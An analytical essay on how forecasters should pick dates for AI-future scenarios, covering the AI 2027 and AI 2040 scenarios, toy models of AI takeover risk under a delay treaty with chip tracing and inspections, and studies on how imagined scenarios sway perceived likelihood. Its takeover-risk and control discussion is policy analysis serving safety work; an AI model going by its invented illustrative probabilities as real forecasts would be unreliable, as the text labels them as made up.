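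When the authors' forecasts moved later, newspapers described the change as a retreat. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner reported in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The AI Futures Project complained that several articles had compared its old most likely year with its new median. Some had also treated results based on Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's view, although the project's website labelled them as Lifland's.

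The first mistake made the change look larger than it was. Kokotajlo's new median, December 2030, is about three and a half years after the middle of 2027, but his old median was 2028, so his median had moved by about two and a half years. His most likely year had moved by only one or two years. The articles were right that he expected AI later than he had in April. The team accepted part of the blame for the confusion because they had not reported their old medians or new most likely years very prominently.

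### The dispute over credibility

Critics feared that the title "AI 2027" would discredit warnings about AI if 2027 passed without disaster. Yudkowsky wrote that he had shaken his head at it because it would attract attention in the short term but lose credibility in 2027, to the detriment of more cooperative people. Another reader thought a date between 2028 and 2030 would have kept the scenario relevant for longer while still seeming startlingly soon to the public.

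Kokotajlo answered that the team would probably have changed the title if Yudkowsky had complained before the launch. The options in their survey to choose the name included "What 2027 Looks Like", an echo of a scenario Kokotajlo published in 2021, and "What Superintelligence Looks Like", which he preferred in hindsight. Someone else objected that AI 2027 has only about seven paragraphs on what superintelligence would look like, and is mostly about how and when it arrives.

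The usual defence of the 2027 date is that a warning can be justified even if the event is unlikely. A town should prepare for a flood that has a 20% chance of coming if the preparations cost less than a fifth of the damage they would prevent. If the team thought superhuman AI had a one in five chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and most people had never considered it, the team had good reason to warn them.

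This is a better defence of publishing a warning than of the title, which gives a year and no probability. One critic argued that most people treat a 10% chance of disaster as either nothing or a certainty, so a vivid story moves them from ignoring it to expecting it. Lifland agreed that the team probably should have made its uncertainty clearer, or taken the time to set the story later when Kokotajlo's median changed. He said they hoped to do better next time, partly by setting scenarios further in the future. The reader he was answering doubted that more disclaimers would have helped, because the citations, graphs and precise numbers made the scenario look more certain than its authors were.

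How much the title damages the scenario's credibility will depend on how AI progresses. One participant in the argument with Yudkowsky thought that if AI has obviously become extraordinary by the end of 2027, nobody will mind that the story was a little early, and that if it hasn't, calling the scenario "AI 2029" wouldn't have helped. This seems right for a delay of a year or two, but if progress stalls for a decade, any date in the 2020s will look foolish.

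For now, the forecasts have moved back towards the original date. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also calculated that, if METR's estimates are right, AI is already speeding up its own development as much as it does five months later in the scenario.

Even if they are right, this doesn't show that 2027 was the best choice in 2025, since a date with a one in five chance will sometimes turn out to be right. It does weaken the case for rewriting the story whenever forecasts change. A team that always used Kokotajlo's median would have moved the story to 2028 in early 2025 and to 2030 that November, then brought it forward again within a year. Each version would have taken months to write and might have been out of date on publication. Stating the probabilities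 separately takes much less work, because the team can update them in an afternoon.

### Why AI 2040 has a late date

*AI 2040: Plan A* came out in July 2026. Its six authors include Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt, whose estimates of decision importance Levin used. The AI Futures Project explained in its announcement that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 in this story if the US and Chinese governments had not delayed it until 2040. The scenario therefore has a default date and a later date that results from the plan.

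The default date again seems to come from forecasts. Before the release, Lifland told AXRP that AGI in the new scenario would probably arrive around 2030 by default. That was close to Kokotajlo's median at the time, whereas Lifland's was 2034 or 2035.

The later date depends on how long a delay the authors think is useful and possible. Alexander explains the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments take control of the supply of new AI chips, trace an estimated 98.5% of existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. They then raise a shared limit on AI capabilities step by step. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it at about the level of the best human experts and use AIs at that level to work on making superintelligence safe.

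Waiting longer gives that work more time, but it also has dangers. The agreement might collapse, as arms control treaties have. A government could train a military AI on the 1.5% of chips that inspectors miss, though the team calculates that this would take more than a decade to give the government a decisive advantage. Better chips and algorithms will eventually let small groups build dangerous systems. Every extra year also brings some risk of nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Alexander concludes that the main work should be finished within a decade or two.

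A simple model shows how these dangers limit the delay. Suppose the risk of AI takeover is 50% with no delay and halves with every three years of waiting, while each year of waiting has a 2% chance of a disaster that ruins the future. After d years, the chance of a good outcome is

(1 − 0.5 × 0.5^(d/3)) × 0.98^d

This rises from 50% with no delay to 78% after eight years, then falls to 66% after twenty. If the yearly risk is 5% instead of 2%, the best delay is only four to five years. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a plan's best arrival date depends on how fast safety improves and how stable the agreement is, as well as on when AI would otherwise arrive.

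The exact year in AI 2040 is partly a storytelling choice. Around 2040, the governments in the scenario give trusted AI systems control over the most dangerous decisions, such as launching nuclear weapons, which makes it much less risky to wait for superintelligence. Alexander says superintelligence follows soon afterwards "just for narrative flow", and that if the AI systems needed until 2100 to be sure it was safe, people should give them that time.

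### When action changes the arrival date

Leverage weighting assumes that people cannot change the arrival date, which affects how much influence they have over the result. This assumption fails in *AI 2040*, where people use their influence to change the date. In Axios' *First look*, Kokotajlo argued that a later date would let society prepare better and solve more of the problems that superintelligence brings.

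Suppose AI has an 80% chance of arriving in 2030 and a 20% chance of arriving in 2040, and the chance of avoiding takeover is 50% if it arrives in 2030 and 70% if it arrives in 2040. A campaign that makes a ten-year delay more likely might move five percentage points of probability from 2030 to 2040. The overall chance of avoiding takeover then rises by 0.05 × 0.2, or one percentage point, even though the chance for each date stays the same. A team that estimates leverage by how much effort improves the outcome within each period will miss this benefit.

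The campaign's benefit should be counted under early arrival, because the campaign matters only if AI would otherwise arrive in 2030. The governments in *AI 2040* have to make their agreement in the late 2020s, so the readers who could bring it about have to act soon. A team that classifies the scenario as late arrival because of its title will wrongly think it has prepared its readers for slow AI progress, when it has given them urgent work to do. The team should record both the default arrival date and the final one, and use probabilities that don't already assume the action it recommends.

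The reason AI arrives late also affects what the world will be like when it does. In Forethought's 2045 worlds, China has had time to catch up with the United States or overtake it. In *AI 2040*, both countries raise the limit on AI together, all AI research is public and dozens of companies reach the frontier. Forethought's estimates of the value of late arrival therefore don't automatically apply to a world where a treaty caused the delay.

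Other plans would give different dates. In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant favoured either a stricter plan meant to gain more than 25 years or tight limits on the supply of computing power, which might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases and, starting from 2030, would put arrival between 2045 and 2060. Another doubted that controlling chips would be enough, because public research might lead to an algorithm that needs very few of them, and wanted restrictions on sharing AI research. Kokotajlo was open to stricter measures if there were political support for them, but worried that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

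Few people expect governments to adopt such a plan soon. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was still good to recommend the right course to an audience that probably wouldn't listen. The value of the effort depends on the chance of success multiplied by the gain. A plan with a 2% chance of adoption that would cut the risk of takeover by 20 percentage points reduces the risk by 0.4 points in expectation, as much as a more modest measure that is certain to cut it by 0.4 points.

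If the November forecasts are right, the plan will be harder to carry out in time. Alexander wrote in July 2026 that the technology for checking what happens inside the data centres would take one to two years to prepare. Even if engineers had started that month, they would finish between July 2027 and July 2028, and a Superhuman AI Researcher may come first. Lifland and colleagues therefore want the whole industry to pause before governments reach an international agreement.

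## Turning the weights into a set of scenarios

A team needs more than probabilities and estimates of leverage to decide how many scenarios to write for each period. Leverage measures what a year of research or a million dollars achieves, but a scenario achieves something only if it changes a reader's decision. A tenth scenario about 2028 may not change any reader's decision.

### What one more scenario adds

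The expected value of a scenario is

value = p × c × b

where p is the probability that AI arrives in the scenario's period, c is the chance that the scenario changes a reader's decision, and b is the good that the new decision does if AI arrives then. Leverage weighting takes account of p and, roughly, of b. It leaves out c, which depends on what readers have already read and planned.

Suppose the officials in a department have read nine scenarios in which AI arrives before 2029. They have an emergency plan for early arrival but haven't thought about the 2040s. A tenth early scenario has a 1% chance of changing a decision, and a first late one has a 20% chance. Let the probability of arrival, p, be 0.28 for the early period and 0.24 for the late one, and let a changed decision do 3 units of good if AI arrives early and 1/3 of a unit if it arrives late. The early scenario is then worth 0.28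 × 0.01 × 3, or 0.0084, and the late one 0.24 × 0.20 × 1/3, or 0.016. The late scenario is worth almost twice as much, even though present effort has nine times as much leverage if AI arrives early.

The value can also be negative. If a vivid story about 2028 leads a reader to abandon a good ten-year project, and AI arrives in 2040, the story has made that reader's decision worse.

Few researchers have measured how often scenarios change decisions. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, ran workshops for American transport agencies. At two of the workshops, experts judged 15 or 16 possible investments, such as highways and ports, and rated their confidence. They then spent half a day on one scenario and judged the investments again. Between 56% and 71% of the judgments changed, including those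 where only the confidence changed.

Much of that change may have had little to do with the scenarios. In the second workshop, experts changed 132 judgments about investments that their group had found clearly useful or clearly wasteful in its scenario. Of these changes, 87 fitted the scenario, but about 66 would have done so if its content had made no difference. There was no control group to show how many people would have changed their answers anyway, because the agencies needed everyone's advice.

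The experts' earlier confidence made a clearer difference. Those who had been certain changed only 37% of their judgments in the second workshop, compared with 71% overall. If AI scenarios work in the same way, c is lower for a safety researcher with firm views on timelines than for a civil servant who has never formed any. An early scenario can therefore be worth writing for the civil servant but not for the researcher.

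### Ten scenarios over four periods

In early 2026, Kokotajlo gave a probability of 28% to the period before January 2029, 35% to the four years from then until January 2033, 13% to the next four years, and 24% to the period after January 2037. Dividing ten scenarios in those proportions gives 2.8, 3.5, 1.3 and 2.4, which round to 3, 4, 1 and 2.

Applying the multipliers of 3, 1, 1 and 1/3 that Levin adapted from a survey gives products of 84, 35, 13 and 8, or shares of 60%, 25%, 9% and 6%. The ten scenarios are then divided 6, 2, 1 and 1 across the four periods. Weighting by leverage therefore adds three scenarios to the first period, taking two from the second and one from the last.

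Both allocations assume logarithmic returns to further scenarios, as the two weighting formulas do. Other returns give different sets. Let w be a period's weight and n its number of scenarios. In the best allocation, a little more effort is worth the same in every period, because otherwise moving effort between periods would help. With logarithmic returns, that extra effort is worth w/n, so n is proportional to w. If benefits grow with the square root of n, it is worth an amount proportional to w/√n, so n is proportional to w². With linear returns, all ten scenarios belong in the period with the highest weight.

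Returns could also fall faster than the logarithm implies. If each further scenario in a period is worth half as much as the one before, the best sets of ten, in order of period, are as follows.

| Returns to further scenarios | Weighted by probability | Weighted by leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0, 10, 0, 0 | 10, 0, 0, 0 |
| Square root | 3, 4, 1, 2 | 8, 2, 0, 0 |
| Logarithmic | 3, 4, 1, 2 | 6, 2, 1, 1 |
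| Each worth half the last | 3, 3, 2, 2 | 4, 3, 2, 1 |

In the bottom row, the choice between the two rules moves only one scenario, from the last period to the first. When scenarios in a period overlap so much that each is worth half as much as the one before, tripling the period's weight adds only about one and a half scenarios. A team that expects its early scenarios to be similar therefore has little reason to argue about leverage. The argument matters much more if the early scenarios would differ in important ways, such as which company leads, whether governments step in and whether anyone loses control.

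The logarithm also makes having one scenario in a period infinitely better than having none, so every period gets at least one, however small its weight. That may be sensible, but it follows from the choice of curve, not from evidence about readers.

CFG dealt with repetition when it built its set. Its staff started with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times as fast, which allow 512 combinations. They dropped the combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest by their implications for decisions. In a story about rivalry between the US and China, for example, they asked whether the availability of powerful open models would change what policymakers should do, and merged the variants if it wouldn't. Experts later persuaded them that the rivalry might last for years without a war. That would call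 for different policies, so they gave the story a second ending.

The same test works for dates. If moving a scenario from 2028 to 2029 wouldn't change any reader's decision, the set needs only one of the two versions.

### Importance sampling

Leverage weighting resembles a statistical method called importance sampling. Suppose an engineer wants to estimate the average yearly loss from a flood that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. If she simulates 1,000 years at that rate, she will get about one flood, which is too few for a good estimate. She can instead make half of the simulated years flood years and multiply each flood's loss by 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. She then has about 500 floods to learn from, and the multiplication keeps the average right by correcting for how often she included them.

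Someone who draws cases with probability q instead of their true probability p has to multiply each result by p/q. An estimate of losses is most precise when q is proportional to p times the size of the loss, which has the same form as p × L. The table shows the p/q correction for the leverage-weighted set of ten.

| Arrival date | Probability (p) | Scenarios | Share of the set (q) | Weight of each scenario (p/q) |
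|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before January 2029 | 28% | 6 | 60% | 0.47 |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 2 | 20% | 1.75 |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 1 | 10% | 1.3 |
| Later or never | 24% | 1 | 10% | 2.4 |

Suppose officials test a policy against the ten scenarios, and it works in two of the six early ones and all four of the others. A simple count gives it a 60% success rate. With the correction, the rate is 81%, because the four early failures together count for less than two ordinary scenarios. Officials who reported the simple count would make the policy look much worse than the team's probabilities imply.

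Even the corrected figure deserves little trust. Importance sampling relies on many random draws, so that the peculiarities of individual draws average out. Writers choose their stories deliberately, and here a single story carries 24% of the weight and represents every arrival date from 2037 onward, as well as no arrival at all. If that story happens to include a treaty, the estimate treats a treaty as certain across that whole range.

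No correction can help with a period that has no scenarios. The square-root allocation of 8, 2, 0 and 0 leaves out two periods with a combined probability of 37%, and reweighting the other scenarios won't show how a policy would do in those periods. The method's most useful lesson is that a team can take more scenarios from the periods where they help most, provided that it covers every period and publishes p.

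### What readers infer from the mix

A reader who counts the stories in the leverage-weighted set will infer a 60% chance of arrival before January 2029, more than twice the 28% that the team believes. A team that did believe 60%, and reduced its probabilities for the other three periods in proportion, would get the same split of 6, 2, 1 and 1 from probability weighting. A reader could not tell from the stories alone which team had written them.

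An experiment on vaccination suggests how far a stated probability can correct this impression. For *The narrative bias revisited*, Betsch, Haase and colleagues (2015) told 277 German students about an invented disease and a vaccine with a stated 5% or 40% chance of side effects. Each student then read 20 short personal accounts. Either one or eight of these (5% or 40%) reported side effects, so the share didn't always match the stated chance.

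Students mostly followed the stated figure when they were asked for a percentage. Its standardised effect on their answers was 0.81, compared with 0.15 for the stories. When they used a line without numbers to mark how risky the vaccine seemed, the stories had the larger effect, 0.43 compared with 0.29. These risk ratings also predicted their intention to get vaccinated better than their probability estimates did.

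In a second experiment, Betsch and colleagues changed the number of stories but not the share reporting side effects, and this made no difference. People seem to respond to the proportions of a set, so a team probably can't rely on readers to overlook them. Stories also raised the sense of risk more readily than they lowered it, so a few calm scenarios about the 2040s may not offset several frightening ones about 2028.

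The parallel with AI is imperfect because the students read what seemed to be reports of real cases, and a sample of real cases is evidence of how common side effects are. Readers of scenarios know that someone made them up. But if the result carries over, readers of a well-labelled set will quote the right probability and still feel and act as if early arrival were more likely.

### Does imagining an event make it seem likelier?

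Even a single scenario might make readers think the events it describes are more likely. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 American undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the coming presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning rated his chances higher than the others did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or bad season for a college football team that had recently been champions. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but didn't affect how many games they predicted it would win.

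Carroll also asked some participants to explain the imagined event, but this had no further effect. One interpretation is that people judge an event's likelihood partly by how easily they can picture it, so the effect may reverse when the event is hard to picture. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (2012), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, attribute the direction of the effect to how easy the disease is to imagine.

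This could favour early scenarios. A writer can use existing companies, politicians and products in a story about 2028, but has to invent most of them for one about 2045. *From probability to plausibility in climate-risk scenarios* (2026) similarly argues that people find it easier to construct climate futures that follow familiar sequences than unprecedented ones. A late scenario full of strange institutions might even make late arrival seem less likely than it did before.

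Repetition matters too, since readers of a set with six early stories imagine early arrival six times. In *Get Real*, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) had 30 students in Boston imagine 90 encounters with people they knew, all set within the next five years. A third were pleasant, a third unpleasant and a third neutral. The next day the students imagined half of the encounters three more times, then imagined all 90 once more and rated how plausible each was from 1 to 5.

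| Type of event | Imagined once that day | Imagined four times that day |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 2.47 | 2.81 |
| Negative | 2.27 | 2.77 |
| Neutral | 2.66 | 2.79 |

The increases were statistically significant for positive and negative events but not for neutral ones. Students whose plausibility ratings rose most also tended to report the largest increases in emotional arousal, detail and ease of imagining. A later experiment with 22 people, *Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events*, found average ratings of 2.93 for often-repeated events and 2.60 for the rest.

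AI takeover is an emotional subject, so repeated early scenarios might have a similar effect. But a half-point rise in plausibility doesn't translate into percentage points of probability. Emotional events also seemed less plausible than neutral ones at first, and repetition only made them seem equally plausible.

In the newest study, *The effects of episodic simulation on the cognitive and emotional expectancies*, Anderson, Clayton McClure and colleagues (2026) asked 187 students to list their personal goals and rate how likely they were to achieve them. One group then imagined achieving their nine most important goals, three times for each goal. Other groups imagined unrelated happy events, pictured neutral scenes or searched for rotated letters. Contrary to the pattern, imagining success didn't raise the students' ratings, either immediately or after ten minutes.

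One possible explanation is that the students had already thought about their goals many times, so a few more minutes added little. This would fit the transport experts, who seldom changed a judgment they had been certain of. It would also mean that the distortion is greatest for newcomers to AI, the readers for whom early scenarios are otherwise most useful. But none of these experiments used long written scenarios about technology, and the size of the effect on readers of AI scenarios is unknown.

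### How to label the scenarios

Each scenario's label should give the milestone, its arrival date and the probability that it arrives in that period, and explain the number of scenarios set in the period. For one of the six early stories, it might read: "AI matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks in 2028. We give this a 28% chance of happening before January 2029, after allowing for deliberate slowdowns. Six of our ten scenarios take place in this period because we think readers can do the most about AI that arrives then." If a plan in the story delays AI, the label should also give the date the milestone would have arrived without the plan.

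The probability shown with a scenario has to refer to its period, because the chance of any particular story is tiny. If arrival before 2029 has a 28% chance, a story set in that period with five independent details, each with a 50% chance of being right, has a probability of 0.28 × 0.5⁵, or less than 1%. Readers who see "28%" beside a title may think it applies to the whole plot.

Dividing the 28% among the six stories would cause a different problem, by making the total seem less likely. In *The Unlikelihood Effect*, Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) told 376 people that everyone had a 58% chance of catching an infection from flea bites. Participants then rated the likelihood on an unmarked scale from 0 to 100. The average rating was 56 when they read about a single type of flea and 61 when they read a list of seven. When the list also gave the small probability for each type, adding up to 58%,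 the average fell to 48.

In another of their experiments, one version described a medicine with a 70% chance of causing a headache. The other version added a second cause with a 0.001% chance. Participants rated a headache as less likely in the second version (6.9 out of 10, compared with 7.5), although the added cause made it slightly more likely.

Readers may therefore overestimate the chance of early arrival when they see six early stories without numbers, and underestimate it when each story is marked 4.7%. These errors won't reliably cancel out, so printing the total probability for the period beside every story in it is safer.

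Probabilities are clearer as numbers than as words. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports an experiment with 1,202 people, in which readers' understanding of probabilities was closer to what the sender intended when they saw numbers, with or without words, than when they saw words alone. "Unlikely (28%)" is fine, but "unlikely" on its own could mean 5% to one official and 40% to another.

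Some readers will still rely on the stories. *Communicating Risk in Intelligence Forecasts* (Dieckmann, 2007) reports that less numerate people rely more on a forecast's narrative, while more numerate people rely more on its stated likelihood. A team writing for the general public therefore has more reason than a team writing for analysts to keep the proportions of its scenario set close to the probabilities.

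The order of the scenarios may also matter. Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) describe an experiment in which people gave reasons why an event might and might not happen, and the side they considered first had more influence on their judgment. They also cite evidence that explaining alternative outcomes reduces bias. A set with six early scenarios could open with a late one, or with a request that readers explain why AI might not arrive until 2045.

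### Sets without probabilities

Many scenario planners would reject these labels because they don't believe in giving scenarios probabilities. Government agencies in the United States and France began using scenarios in the 1950s, and the oil company Shell adopted them in the late 1960s. Shell's response to the 1973 oil crisis made the method famous, and 38% of Fortune 1000 companies reported using it by 1981. Phadnis and colleagues quote a description of the method's purpose at Shell as "changing minds, not making plans".

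CFG considered assigning likelihoods to its AI scenarios but decided against it. It wanted policymakers to take each scenario seriously and discuss the decisions that might lead to it, rather than ask which was most likely. Leaving out likelihoods also has practical advantages, since an official who sees 13% beside a scenario may skip it, and colleagues who disagree about timelines can use the same set if it has no likelihoods attached.

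But a team that doesn't publish its probabilities still has to judge them. CFG discarded combinations that it found implausible, which is a rough judgment of probability. It also left out futures with powerful open models and no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse mattered more for policy. That is reasonable for scenarios meant to guide preparation, but readers who see only the finished set could easily conclude that open models nearly always lead to disaster.

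A team also can't assume that a range of scenarios will make readers suitably uncertain. Phadnis and colleagues describe two earlier experiments with opposite results. Business students gave wider ranges for their forecasts after using scenarios, while psychology students became more confident in theirs. The transport experts' average confidence barely changed, from 81.1% to 81.4%.

There is better evidence that scenarios change the kind of plan people choose. In a third workshop, 27 experts chose between specific projects and more flexible ways of funding transport. After they worked through several scenarios, the least flexible option's share of their recommendations fell from 65% to 50%. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, using a computer tool that presented the future through either scenarios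 or forecasts. Those with scenarios more often chose strategies that worked reasonably well across the range of futures, largely because they paid more attention to the worst cases.

This approach favours actions that are useful whenever AI arrives. It could also lead to waste, because focusing on the worst case makes sense only if that case is likely enough, or bad enough, to justify preparing for it. Deciding that still requires at least a rough probability.

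### Looking for futures in which plans fail

Robust decision-making offers another way to choose scenarios without fixing the probabilities first. Analysts use a computer model to test a proposed plan under thousands of combinations of assumptions, then look for what the failures have in common. Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, studied a version called scenario discovery, in which statistical algorithms search the simulation results for groups of futures where the proposed policy misses its goals, and each group is treated as a scenario.

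Suppose a government plans a law that will take effect in July 2029 and cover any AI system trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Suppose also that by 2038, better algorithms will let developers build dangerous systems below that threshold. When the team tests the law against every arrival date from 2027 to 2045, it finds that the law fails for dates before July 2029, because it is not yet in force, and for dates from 2038 onward, because it no longer covers all dangerous systems. The team would therefore write one scenario for 2028 and another for the early 2040s.

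Robust decision-making would produce no scenarios set between January 2029 and January 2037, when the law works. Yet on Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast, arrival in that period had a 48% chance, so probability weighting would place five of the ten scenarios there. The methods differ because robust decision-making is a search for scenarios that would change the plan, which is close to estimating c in the formula for a scenario's value. A scenario in which the existing plan works may reassure readers, but it gives them little reason to do anything new.

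Probability matters again when the team decides which failures to fix. An emergency power to halt dangerous models might cost 1 unit and prevent a loss of 6 if AI arrives before the law takes effect. The power is worth having if the chance of such an early arrival is above one in six, or about 17%. Kokotajlo's estimate of 28% would justify it and Ord's of about 10% would not, although their milestones differ. The team only has to agree on whether the probability is above or below 17%.

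This approach needs a model of how well a plan would perform, and nobody has a reliable one for AI takeover, so a small team would have to replace the simulations with expert judgment. It would also find that almost every plan fails if AI arrives next month, but a story about such a failure helps readers only if they can still do something about it. The team would therefore have to discard failures that no available action could prevent, which is a judgment about leverage.

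Scenario teams also write for many readers, whose plans have different gaps. The teams could ask a sample of readers what they would do if AI arrived in 2028, 2032, 2036 or 2045, and note the dates for which readers have no answer. After drafting the scenarios, the teams could run the comparison that the transport agencies couldn't. They would give one group an extra early scenario, another an extra late one and a third neither, and ask all three groups about their plans before and after.

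The results would show whether a sixth early scenario is worth including. With the probabilities and multipliers used above, a late scenario has to change about ten times as many decisions as an early one to be worth as much. With the milder multipliers of 1.5 and 2/3, that ratio falls below three. A first late scenario could plausibly reach it for readers who already have five early ones.
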